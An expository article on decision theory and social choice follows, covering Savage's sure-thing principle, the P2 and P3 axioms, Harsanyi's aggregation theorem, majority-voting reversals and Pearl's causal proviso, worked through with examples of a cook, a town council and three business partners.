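# The Sure-Thing Principle for Societies, and Whether It Can Be Combined with Aggregating Subjective Beliefs

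## Acts, subjective expected utility and social preferences

The sure-thing principle is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. If you would choose an option supposing that some event happens, and would also choose it supposing that the event does not happen, then you should choose it without knowing which. Suppose a town council would raise its river wall if the coming winters turned out wet, and would also raise it if they turned out dry, because a road will run along the top. Under the principle, the council can raise the wall without waiting for a forecast. The statistician Leonard Savage named the principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) and drew on it to motivate three of his seven axioms of rational choice, though many later writers use the name for only one of them.

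Savage had mainly a single person in mind, but groups make many large decisions, and their members disagree about what is likely as well as about what is good. Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking. One of its problems is whether such a group can follow the sure-thing principle and also respect the unanimous wishes of its members. Most of the terms needed to state this problem are Savage's.

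### States, events and acts

A state is one complete way the world might turn out, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states, such as the states in which it rains. An outcome (Savage called it a "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person who chooses. An act is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state, so two options that yield the same outcome in every state count as one act.

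Savage illustrated this with a cook who has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet; five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet; a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet; a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet; a good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

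The cook may also be unsure what an act would do, for instance whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet. The states must then include this uncertainty too, so there are four of them, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet.

Much of the theory relies on combining acts. The act "f on E, h elsewhere" yields what f yields if the true state lies in the event E, and what h yields otherwise. One example is "break the egg into the bowl if it is good, throw it away if it is rotten." This act yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash in either case. A cook could carry it out only by knowing whether the egg is good before breaking it. The axioms still apply to this act, because they cover every assignment of outcomes to states, feasible or not.

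An event is null for a person if changing what acts yield on that event never affects her preferences, so in effect she treats it as impossible.

### Subjective expected utility

A person maximises subjective expected utility (SEU) if she ranks acts by the number

V(f) = p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)).

Here p(s) is her own probability for state s, f(s) is the outcome of act f in that state, and u is a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome and is the same in all states.

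Suppose the cook values a six-egg omelet at 10, a five-egg omelet at 8 and no omelet at 0, and subtracts one point for washing a saucer or wasting a good egg. If p is her probability that the egg is good, then breaking it into the bowl is worth 10p to her, breaking it into the saucer 7 + 2p, and throwing it away 8 − p. She should throw it away if p is below 1/3, use the bowl if p is above 7/8, and use the saucer in between. Two cooks with the same tastes may therefore choose differently if they disagree about how likely the egg is to be good.

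Savage did not start from such numbers. He started from a person's preferences between acts and laid down conditions on them. The first six are these:

- P1: she can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- P2 (separability): her ranking of two acts that agree outside an event does not depend on what they yield outside it.
- P3 (state-independence): she ranks one outcome above another in the same way whichever non-null event they fall on.
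- P4 (comparative probability): which of two events she prefers to bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: there is at least one pair of outcomes of which she strictly prefers one.
- P6: if she prefers one act to another, then for any outcome at all, however good or terrible, there is a way of dividing the states into finitely many events such that putting that outcome on any one of them, in either act, leaves her preference as it was.

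A seventh, more technical axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. By Savage's theorem, anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks acts by their SEU. Her preferences determine her probabilities uniquely and her utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

The proof recovers beliefs from bets. Suppose someone can pick a brown egg or a white one, and wins a dollar if the egg she picks is good. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it more likely to be good than the white one, and under P4 she would pick the same egg for any other prize. To turn such comparisons into numbers, we divide the states into n events that she considers nearly equally probable, which P6 and the other axioms make possible for every n. We then count how many of these events can be combined before she considers their union more probable than the event in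 question. As n grows, this count divided by n converges to her probability for the event.

We then assign utilities, giving the six-egg omelet a utility of 1 and no omelet a utility of 0. The utility of a five-egg omelet is the probability p at which she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives her a six-egg omelet with probability p and no omelet otherwise.

P6 requires infinitely many states, so the omelet table, which has only two, does not satisfy it. Savage defended P6 by letting the description of the world include the tosses of a coin. If you would rather bet on one event than on another, you can choose a run of tosses so long that adding any particular sequence of heads and tails to the less attractive event would not change your preference.

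None of this limits which probabilities a person may hold. Savage offered the axioms chiefly as a way for people to check that their own decisions are consistent, much as they might use logic. He doubted that reasonable people with the same tastes and the same information would always act alike. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this doubt, but insisted that, until someone showed otherwise, we must be prepared for people to reason and still disagree.

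### Preferences for a society

A social preference is a ranking of acts that we attribute to society, or to a planner acting for it. A committee needs one when its members must adopt a single proposal. So does an insurer that consults several hydrologists about a flood plain but must quote one premium, or a government that chooses flood defences on behalf of people who take no part in the decision. Savage noted that economists often treat families, corporations and nations as if they were individuals, and that a theory of personal choice might apply to them too, perhaps even better than to people. If so, it is natural to want their rankings to satisfy P1 to P6.

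For group decisions, however, Savage suggested only a rule of thumb. He considered groups like a jury, whose members share a utility function because they take their values from the law, but disagree about the facts. For each act, the group works out how much expected utility each member thinks the group would lose by choosing it over the act that member considers best. The group then chooses the act for which the largest of these losses is smallest.

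In his example, Peter is certain that 55% of an electorate voted for some measure, Paul is certain that 55% voted against it, and the two must place one joint bet on the result after seeing a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Under the rule, they agree in advance to bet with the majority of the sample. Each expects to lose almost nothing (about 0.0008 of the stake, compared with half of it if there were no sample), because each is confident that the sample majority will match his belief. After they count the sample, one of them is bound to attribute its result to extremely bad luck.

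So two people can act together without forming a joint opinion about the vote. Savage acknowledged that under his rule an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a hundred do, and that members may gain by lying about their probabilities. The rule also picks an act from a menu and does not give the complete ranking that P1 requires. To get a ranking for society, one has to say how it should depend on the members' rankings.

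### Before and after the uncertainty

We can judge an act for a society ex ante, while the true state is uncertain, or ex post, by its outcome once the state is known. In the ex ante approach, each member values the whole act using her own probabilities and utilities, and society works from those valuations. A planner has to choose before the state is known, so judging ex post means first evaluating how good the outcome would be for society in each state, then weighting the states by society's probabilities, which need not be those of any member.

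The usual link between members and society is the Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, by which society should go along with its members where they are unanimous. Applied to acts before the uncertainty is resolved, it is the ex ante Pareto principle, and it comes in three forms:

- Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two acts, so is society.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one act to another, so does society.
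- Strong Pareto: if at least one member strictly prefers one act to another and the rest either share that preference or are indifferent, then society strictly prefers it.

The difference between weak and strong Pareto matters because a society that copies one member's ranking satisfies weak Pareto and Pareto indifference, but violates strong Pareto when that member is indifferent between two acts and someone else is not.

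An ex post version of the Pareto principle applies only to outcomes. If all members rank one outcome above another, so should society. The ex ante principle already includes this, because an outcome amounts to an act that yields the same thing in every state. It also requires society to defer to the members when they agree about a gamble, and their views of a gamble depend on their probabilities as well as their tastes.

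### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known result about combining these ideas is in John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin (1994) ranked it among the most fascinating theorems of early social choice theory. Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, whose outcomes have stated probabilities, as in roulette. Economists call this "risk", as distinct from "uncertainty", where people must supply the probabilities themselves, as bettors do at a horse race.

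Suppose that every member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does so too, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then society's utility function W is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

With Pareto indifference alone, some of the weights might be negative or zero. If we add strong Pareto, we can take them all to be positive, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

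If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference so is society. Society's expected utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two. The same is true of society, because it also ranks lotteries by expected utility. With a biased coin, the halfway point becomes an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. Society's expected utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve all these averages.

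Harsanyi later described the philosophical assumptions behind the result as "almost trivial", and he took it as support for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total or average welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a utility function derived from choices among lotteries may not measure welfare at all. The cube of such a function ranks the lotteries in the same order, and the original's only special merit is that it fits the expected-utility formula. The weights also depend on how each member's utility function is scaled. Doubling all the numbers in one member's function halves her weight but changes nothing about her preferences. Mongin and Pivato think the more vehement critics went from saying that these utilities might not measure welfare to concluding that they do not. Harsanyi's formula holds whichever side is right.

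Its dependence on shared probabilities is a more serious limit. In the river wall example, raising the wall is worth 10 to a shopkeeper on the bank if the winters are wet and 2 if they are dry. For a haulier, who can use the new road only in dry winters, it is worth 0 if they are wet and 5 if they are dry. Both put the probability of wet winters at 0.4, and society weights the two equally. Judged ex ante, the wall is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 to the shopkeeper and 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the haulier, for a total of 8.2. Judged ex post, it is worth 10 to the pair in wet winters and 7 in dry ones, for an expected total of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2. The totals match because both people's utilities are multiplied by the same probabilities, so the order in which society adds across people and states doesn't affect the result.

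Nobody has reason to dispute the probabilities at a roulette table, but in Savage's framework each member has her own. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved that Harsanyi's result does not in general extend to this setting. If the haulier puts the chance of wet winters at 0.8 while the shopkeeper stays at 0.4, which probability should the council use? Can it use any single one without overriding something they agree on?

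## What the sure-thing principle asks of a society

Savage introduced the principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying some property. How good a buy it is depends on the next presidential election, so he asks whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and decides he would. He reaches the same answer for the Republican. Savage concluded that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that "finds such ready acceptance," except perhaps the assumption that a person can rank her options consistently.

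Savage still declined to make the principle an axiom. The businessman reasons about what he would do if he *knew* the winner, but Savage's framework has no term for knowledge, only states, outcomes and preferences between acts. Adding one would have required further axioms. Savage therefore treated the principle as a "loose" one that suggests formal postulates, and wrote P2 and P3 to replace it. Baccelli and Hartmann observe in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023) that later writers have mostly reserved the name for P2, and that few have asked how the two axioms fit together.

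### P2 and P3 as case-by-case rules

Write a ≽ b for "a is at least as good as b". P2 requires, for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E, that

(f on E, h elsewhere) ≽ (g on E, h elsewhere) if and only if (f on E, h′ elsewhere) ≽ (g on E, h′ elsewhere).

P3 requires, for all outcomes x and y, every act h and every non-null event E, that

x ≽ y if and only if (x on E, h elsewhere) ≽ (y on E, h elsewhere),

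where x on its own means getting x in every state.

The businessman doesn't know who will win, but he can compare two plans that differ only if the Democrat wins. One plan buys the property in that case and the other does not, and both put his money in bonds if the Republican wins. Under P2, his preference between the plans would be the same if anything else replaced the bonds in both, so we can treat it as his preference given a Democratic win. Under P3, if he prefers one outcome to another in general, he also prefers it given a Democratic win.

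Baccelli and Hartmann show that, when a ranking is complete and transitive (P1), each formula is equivalent to a rule that looks much more like reasoning by cases. We divide the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ.

- D2, equivalent to P2: if there is an act h such that (f on Eᵢ, h elsewhere) ≽ (g on Eᵢ, h elsewhere) for every Eᵢ, then f ≽ g.
- D3, equivalent to P3: if f and g each yield a single outcome on every Eᵢ, and f's outcome is at least as good as g's on all of them, then f ≽ g.

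Under both rules, f must be strictly better than g if one of the comparisons is strict (for D3, on a non-null event). D2 covers events that resolve only some of the uncertainty. For example, the businessman may learn that the Democrat has won and still not know what will happen to rents. D3 covers events that settle what each act yields, and its first half amounts to statewise dominance.

The proof that P2 implies D2 takes only a few lines when there are two events, E and not-E. Suppose that f is at least as good as g given each of them:

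(f on E, h elsewhere) ≽ (g on E, h elsewhere)
(h on E, f elsewhere) ≽ (h on E, g elsewhere).

P2 lets us replace h with whatever we like. We put f in the first line and g in the second:

f ≽ (g on E, f elsewhere)
(g on E, f elsewhere) ≽ g.

By transitivity, f ≽ g. With more events, we swap f for g on one event at a time and get a longer chain. For the converse, suppose that (f on E, h elsewhere) ≽ (g on E, h elsewhere), and replace h with h′ in both acts. The new acts compare on E as the old ones did and are identical outside E, so D2 implies the same ranking, which is what P2 requires.

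Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, seems to contradict this equivalence by arguing that P2 is strictly stronger than the businessman's reasoning. The two results define preferring f given E differently. D2 requires the comparison to hold for one common act h, whereas Liu requires it to hold for every h. Suppose someone dislikes not knowing which of two prizes she will get, so she ranks either prize for certain above any gamble between them. Whether she prefers the first prize on E then depends on which prize she gets elsewhere. By Liu's definition she has no preference between the prizes given E, so the case-by-case rule never applies to her and she cannot break it, though she violates P2. The rule also doesn't apply to a society that would rather toss a coin between two claimants than pick one, as in an objection by the economist Peter Diamond. Liu's version is therefore easier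 to accept, but it doesn't apply in the very cases where people dispute P2.

### What the two axioms share

One can accept either P2 or P3 without the other. Suppose a town prefers a heated shelter to a swimming pool in a cold year and the pool to the shelter in a hot one. If the town ranks acts by adding up the value of each act's outcome in every state, it satisfies P2, because any state in which two acts have the same outcome adds the same amount to both totals. It violates P3, because its ranking of the shelter and the pool depends on the weather.

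Conversely, a pension fund can satisfy P3 but violate P2. Suppose the fund faces three equally likely states and scores each act by its average payoff minus one sixth of the gap between its best and worst payoffs. A higher payoff in any state raises the score, so the fund satisfies P3. An act with payoffs (4, 4, 4) scores 4, and one with payoffs (3, 6, 4) scores about 3.8, so the fund prefers the first. If the payoff in the third state rises from 4 to 10 for both acts, the first scores 5 and the second about 5.2. The fund has reversed its preference because of a payoff that the two acts share, which P2 forbids.

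The axioms do have a common core, which Baccelli and Hartmann call A1. For all outcomes x and y, all acts h and h′ and every event E,

(x on E, h elsewhere) ≽ (y on E, h elsewhere) if and only if (x on E, h′ elsewhere) ≽ (y on E, h′ elsewhere).

This is P2 restricted to acts that yield a single outcome on E. It also follows from P3, because both comparisons must agree with the general ranking of x and y if E is non-null, and both are ties if E is null. To get from A1 to all of P2, one must add that when f is better than g on one part of E and worse on another, the way a person settles this trade-off does not depend on what happens outside E. To get from A1 to P3, one adds instead that two outcomes keep the same order when they move from an event to its complement.

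Anyone who accepts P2 need only add "obvious dominance" to reach P3. This condition says that if the worst outcome of f is at least as good as the best outcome of g, then f ≽ g (with a matching clause for strict preference). The town with the shelter and the pool violates it, though few people would reject it as a condition on a society. Suppose the town prefers a shelter every year to a pool every year. Obvious dominance then ranks "a shelter every year" at least as high as "a pool in hot years, a shelter in cold ones", because no outcome of the second plan is better than a shelter. But the town sensibly prefers the second plan. Whether P3 is a fair demand on a society therefore depends a good deal on how fully we describe the outcomes. If we treat "a pool in a hot year" and "a pool in a cold year" as different outcomes, the example no longer counts against P3.

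A person can also satisfy P2 for some events and not for others. She may follow it for the roll of a die but violate it when she does not know the odds, as in Ellsberg's paradox. *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle* (Denti and Pomatto, 2024) shows that, under conditions that include statewise dominance and continuity, if P2 holds for two events and for their complements, it also holds for the event that at least one of them occurs and the event that both occur.

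### Three partners vote

Suppose a firm with three partners faces the businessman's decision. Let f be buying the property, g leaving it, and E the event that the Democrat wins, so that not-E is a Republican win. Each partner ranks acts by SEU. For each state, we subtract her utility for g from her utility for f and multiply the difference by her probability for that state. Her advantage for f on E is the sum of these products over the states in E, and her advantage for f on not-E is the sum over the remaining states. She prefers f to g if the two advantages add up to more than zero.

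| Partner | Advantage for f on E | Advantage for f on not-E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Ben | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Cleo | +1 | +1 | +2 |

If the partners vote after the election, the firm buys the property whoever wins. Ada and Cleo outvote Ben if the Democrat wins, and Ben and Cleo outvote Ada if the Republican wins. But if they vote before the election, Ada and Ben outvote Cleo and the firm doesn't buy. This can happen even if the partners agree on each candidate's chances. The same figures arise if all three give the Democrat a one-half chance of winning and Ada, for example, would gain 2 from the purchase under a Democrat and lose 6 under a Republican.

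The firm has broken the businessman's rule even though majority voting satisfies the formula of P2. When the partners compare (f on E, h elsewhere) with (g on E, h elsewhere), h adds the same amount to both sides of each partner's calculation, so it cancels. Ada and Cleo vote for the first act and Ben votes for the second, whatever h is. Majority voting also satisfies the formula of P3, provided every partner treats E as possible.

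What fails is transitivity. Consider the mixed act "g on E, f elsewhere", an agreement to buy that lapses if the Democrat wins.

| Vote | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f against "g on E, f elsewhere" | f | mixed act | f | f |
| "g on E, f elsewhere" against g | g | mixed act | mixed act | mixed act |
| g against f | g | g | f | g |

So f beats the mixed act, the mixed act beats g, and g beats f. The first two votes are the two steps of the proof that P2 implies D2. The firm accepts both steps but rejects the conclusion, because the proof also needs a transitive ranking, which majority voting does not guarantee. Savage's caveat about "simple ordering", his name for P1, matters much more for a committee than for a businessman.

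### The same reversal in voting theory

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can rank three options in a circle. A theorem in Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) explains why the partners keep P2 and lose transitivity. Grandi treats a rationality condition as a set of requirements of the form "this or that or …". With an odd number of voters, majority voting always preserves the condition exactly when no requirement needs more than two parts. To break a two-part requirement, one majority would have to reject the first part and another majority the second. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have broken the requirement herself. Three majorities need not share a member, so majority voting can break a requirement that needs three parts even when every voter meets it.

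For strict preferences, P2 links only two comparisons at a time. Transitivity links three, because if a is preferred to b and b is preferred to c, then a must be preferred to c. The businessman's rule also links three, because it goes from a preference given E and a preference given not-E to a preference overall.

Grandi's examples include the "discursive dilemma", in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. One majority finds that there was a valid contract, another majority finds that the defendant broke it, and yet another finds the defendant not liable. The judges' yes and no answers follow the same pattern as the partners' answers on whether to buy given a Democrat, given a Republican, and overall.

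The partners' problem most closely resembles that of a legislature voting on packages of bills. If we replace events with bills, and acts with lists of which bills pass, P2 requires that a voter's preference on some bills not depend on whether the others pass. Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017), in *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*, call such preferences separable. They note, crediting Hollard and Le Breton, that if every voter's preferences are separable, then so are the majority's. They also note that if any package beats all the others, it must be the one containing the majority's choice on each bill. That package can still lose if voters trade votes. In the firm, Ada cares most about not owning the property under a Republican, and Ben about not owning it under a Democrat. Each gives up the purchase in the case where it would bring a small gain, and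 together they defeat it in both cases.

Gehrlein and colleagues also worked out how often this happens. With two bills, the package that wins bill by bill always beats the two packages that differ from it on one bill, so it can fail only by losing to its exact opposite, as f loses to g. If each voter in a large electorate is equally likely to hold any of the eight separable rankings of the four packages, some package beats all the others about 83.3% of the time, and the reversal occurs in the remaining one case in six. If instead every way of dividing the voters among the eight rankings is equally likely, the reversal occurs in one case in eight. Real committees do not draw their preferences at random, but the figures suggest that the partners' numbers are not very unusual.

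The reversal is rarer when voters care equally about every issue. In *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, Kelly (1989) describes an election with three issues and five voters, each of whom votes for the candidate she agrees with on more issues. Three voters agree with candidate A on two issues each, and the other two agree with A on none. A wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters side with the opponent. In Kelly's simulations this happened in about 1.5% of random cases with five voters and three issues, and in about 3.6% with 21 voters. He also proved that whenever it happens with three issues, no combination of positions beats all the others. With two issues of equal concern, the reversal cannot occur, because a voter who agrees with each candidate on one issue is indifferent.

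Voters who maximise SEU usually give some events more weight than others, because they have more at stake in them or consider them more probable. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, let each voter choose her own weights, which add up to 1. Ada would give 1/4 to a Democratic win and 3/4 to a Republican one, Ben would do the reverse, and Cleo would give 1/2 to each. In their terminology, the firm's vote is an instance of Anscombe's paradox, in which the position that follows the majority on each issue loses to its opposite.

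They show that this paradox cannot occur if the voters put, on average, at least three quarters of their weight on issues where they agree with the majority position. To defeat that position, more voters must oppose it than support it. Each opponent disagrees with it on more than half of her weight, and each abstainer on exactly half, so the average disagreement across all voters would be more than a quarter, which the condition rules out. The partners' average agreement is one half, well below the threshold, because Ada and Ben each agree with buying on a quarter of their weight and Cleo on all of hers. A firm that wanted to vote candidate by candidate could use this condition to test whether the result is safe from reversal in a later vote, but only if the partners report their weights honestly.

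Counting votes ignores how much each partner cares. If the firm adds the advantages instead, it gets −1 on E, −1 on not-E and −2 in total, so it rejects the purchase in each case and overall. Sums are ordinary numbers, so ranking acts by them cannot produce a cycle, and the parts that two acts share still cancel. But adding requires the partners to put their utilities on a common scale, which majority voting does not.

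### When the choice changes the event

The businessman's reasoning also depends on Savage's unstated assumption that buying the property cannot affect the presidential election. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the story to an election for mayor and supposed that the purchase would improve the Democrat's chances. If the businessman expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city, he may have good reason not to buy, even though he would be glad to own the property whoever won. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, uses this example to argue that the principle needs a causal proviso: the choice between the acts must not change the probability of the event.

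Suppose the town council with the river wall considers a different event, whether developers build houses on the meadow behind it.

| | Houses on the meadow | No houses |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the wall | −40 | 10 |
| Leave it | −60 | 0 |

Raising the wall is better in both columns, since it prevents most floods if houses are built there and still gives the town its road if they are not. But developers are much more willing to build behind a high wall, so raising it increases the chance of houses from 0.1 to 0.7. The expected value of raising it is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10 = −25, and that of leaving it is 0.1 × (−60) + 0.9 × 0 = −6, so the council should leave the wall as it is. Choosing the option that is better in both columns was sound when the council considered wet and dry winters, because the wall does not change the weather, but it is a mistake here because the wall changes the chance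 of houses.

If the events are equally probable under both acts, the act that is better in every column has the higher expected value. If their probabilities differ, it may not. Pearl writes the proviso as

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where "do(f)" means that someone chooses f, as opposed to merely finding out that f is the case.

Jeffrey had proposed a stricter condition, that the states be statistically independent of the acts. Pearl objects that this would rule out too much. Towns in wet valleys are more likely to raise their walls, so learning that a town has raised its wall makes wet winters there more probable. But the wall does not cause the rain, so a council in such a valley can still reason case by case about the weather.

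The statistician Colin Blyth devised a betting game that shows how the proviso can fail without anyone influencing the world. Suppose a hospital's treated patients recover more often than its untreated ones, both among mild cases (90% against 80%) and among severe ones (40% against 30%). Four in five treated patients are severe cases, and four in five untreated patients are mild ones. You choose one of the two groups, draw a patient's file from it at random, and win a dollar if that patient recovered. Whether the file turns out to be a mild or a severe case, you would rather have drawn it from the treated patients. Yet only 50% of the treated patients recovered overall, against 70% of the untreated, so you should draw from the untreated. Your choice of group changes the probability of drawing a mild case. Blyth told Pearl that Savage was concerned about the game at first and later denied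 that it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is a counterexample only to the principle without the proviso.

Public bodies can make the same error when they judge a policy group by group. Suppose doctors class three people as healthy, who will live to 80, 80 and 70, and two as ill, who will live to 60 and 50. A new screening test finds an early illness in the person who will live to 70, so doctors reclassify that person as ill. Average lifespan rises from about 77 to 80 among the healthy and from 55 to 60 among the ill, though nobody lives longer. Doctors call this stage migration. A health ministry that approved the test because survival had improved in both groups would be applying the sure-thing principle even though the test had changed who belonged to each group.

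In Savage's framework, the remedy is to describe the states more fully, as with the cook who did not know what a rotten egg would do to the omelet. For the council, each state should specify how the developers would respond to each choice: they build in any case (probability 0.1), they build only if the town raises the wall (0.6), or they never build (0.3). Raising the wall is better in the first and third states. In the second, raising it yields −40 and not raising it yields 0, so raising the wall no longer dominates and the council has to weigh the probabilities.

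## Unanimity plus the sure-thing principle gives a weighted sum of expected utilities

The three partners could escape their cycle by adding up their advantages instead of counting votes. A society that has to satisfy both P2 and strong Pareto has hardly any other choice. Given some assumptions about the variety of acts available, it must rank acts by

W(f) = λ₁·EU₁(f) + λ₂·EU₂(f) + … + λₙ·EUₙ(f),

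where EUᵢ(f) is member i's expected utility for act f, calculated with her own probabilities, and each λᵢ is a positive weight. This is Harsanyi's formula without the shared probabilities. Under it, the council with the river wall need not choose between the shopkeeper's probability of wet winters (0.4) and the haulier's (0.8). The wall is worth 5.2 to the shopkeeper and 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the haulier, so with equal weights it is worth 6.2 to the council.

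### The derivation

Suppose every member ranks acts by SEU, and society's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that very small changes in what acts yield never reverse a strict preference.

As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference means that society's value for an act can depend only on the list of the members' expected utilities:

V(f) = F(EU₁(f), EU₂(f), …, EUₙ(f)).

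By strong Pareto, F rises whenever one member's expected utility rises and nobody else's falls. F could still take many forms, such as the sum of the expected utilities or their product, which would favour equal shares.

P2 lets us split society's value by state, thanks to a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. As Denti and Pomatto state it, the theorem concerns rankings of lists of numbers in which at least three positions matter. Suppose such a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and the positions where two lists agree never affect how they compare. Then it ranks lists by a sum with one term for each position. The theorem also holds if each position contains the utilities of all the members instead of a single number, provided that these can vary continuously. If the positions are states, the condition about agreement is P2. Society must therefore rank acts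 by a sum of the form

v₁(f(s₁)) + v₂(f(s₂)) + … + vₘ(f(sₘ)),

with a separate value function for each state.

Debreu's theorem needs at least three states. The pension fund that subtracted points for the gap between its best and worst payoffs violated P2 with three states, but with two it would satisfy P2, because a higher payoff in one state would be better whatever the other state paid. Even then, no sum over states would rank acts the way its score does.

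Society now has two formulas for the same ranking. One depends only on each member's total, and the other adds up the states. We can rescale F so that both formulas give the same numbers, and call the rescaled function G. We also pick some outcome o and give it the value zero on every scale. Take an act that yields o everywhere except in state s, and let x be the list of the members' expected utilities for it. Let y be the list for an act that yields o everywhere except in state t. An act that combines the two, yielding what the first yields in s and what the second yields in t, gives the members the totals x + y. Since society's value is a sum over states, it must also be worth as much as the two acts together:

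G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y).

If we had not fixed a common zero, the three terms could involve three different functions, and we would have Pexider's equation.

Multiplying the members' expected utilities fails this test. The lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and o all have the product 0, but the sum of the first two, (1, 1), has the product 1, and no rescaling of the product can fix this. Setting y equal to x shows that doubling a list must double its value. Repeating the argument shows that multiplying a list by any fraction multiplies its value by the same fraction, and continuity extends this to the numbers in between. So G must be linear, which gives the formula for W.

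### How rich the set of acts must be

The last step works only if x and y can vary freely, which places two conditions on the members. One is that each member considers at least two states possible. If a member were certain of s, her expected utility would come entirely from s, and society could replace her expected utility with its cube without violating P2.

For each member, there must also be a pair of acts such that she strictly prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) calls this "independent prospects". It amounts to requiring that no member's utility function be a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, as Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* showed for outcomes that include lotteries. If two members have identical preferences, society can still rank acts by a weighted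 sum, but the weights are not unique, because only the combined weight of the two matters.

The condition is easier to meet for whole acts than for the outcomes in every state. Mongin imagines two people on holiday. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and is indifferent between a picnic and a swim, while the quiet one cares only about the choice between the picnic and the swim. In bad weather, both are indifferent among all four activities, so no pair of bad-weather outcomes gives one person a preference and leaves the other indifferent. A pair of acts can do this. If two plans differ only in that one has them climb in good weather and the other has them canoe, the adventurous person prefers the climbing plan and the quiet one is indifferent.

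Debreu's theorem also needs outcomes that vary continuously, such as sums of money or lotteries. Savage's framework does not require more than a few outcomes, because P6 ensures that there are many states. We can vary a member's expected utility in tiny steps by enlarging or shrinking the event on which she receives a prize.

### Related theorems

Mongin reached the same formula from different assumptions. He let each act yield a lottery in each state, and required society's preferences over such acts to satisfy the expected utility axioms for lotteries, which imply P2. Harsanyi's argument about tossing a coin between two lotteries then applies directly to acts. Society's utility for an outcome in a given state must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities for that outcome in that state (plus a constant), with the same weights in every state. The members' utilities may also vary with the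 state.

As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights can have any sign under Pareto indifference alone and are all positive under strong Pareto. Weak Pareto makes them zero or positive, provided everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of acts the same way. Conversely, any positive weights give a society that satisfies every version of Pareto. Mongin described this direction as "mathematically trivial"; it was harder to show that the assumptions allow only a weighted sum.

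Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, proved a representation theorem in Savage's framework. They assumed Pareto indifference and that society has a state-dependent expected utility, meaning that it adds up values over states and may use a different utility function in each. According to the summary in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont 2018), society's utility function over acts is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The derivation above assumes less about society, since it obtains the sum over states from P2 and continuity, but it needs outcomes that vary continuously. The two starting points are close, because dropping P3 and P4 while keeping P2 leads to state-dependent expected utility, as Gajdos and colleagues observe.

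A condition weaker than P2 is enough for this result. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, arrange utilities in a grid with a row for each member and a column for each state. They assume that society's ranking is continuous and that raising any number in a grid makes the grid rank higher. If two grids differ only in one member's row, society follows that member's own ranking of the two rows. If they differ only in one state's column, society's ranking does not depend on what the other columns contain. This column condition is P2 restricted to single states. The two conditions overlap in every cell, and together they imply that society ranks grids by a sum with a separate term for each cell, even with only two members and two states. If each member also ranks her own row by SEU, her terms must be proportional to her probabilities times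 her utilities, which again gives the weighted sum.

Their theorem also allows some grids to be impossible, as when one member can gain only if another loses. But the set of possible grids must be connected, meaning that one can move gradually from any possible grid to any other. It must also remain connected when one holds a single number fixed or considers only grids that society ranks as equal.

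### Where the weights come from

None of these theorems determines the weights. As in Harsanyi's formula, each weight depends on how that member's utility function is scaled, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we have chosen a scale for each member. Sprumont objects that the theorems don't specify how to choose these scales, or how the choice should change when people's preferences change. The theorems therefore don't give a society a procedure it could adopt before it knows what its members want.

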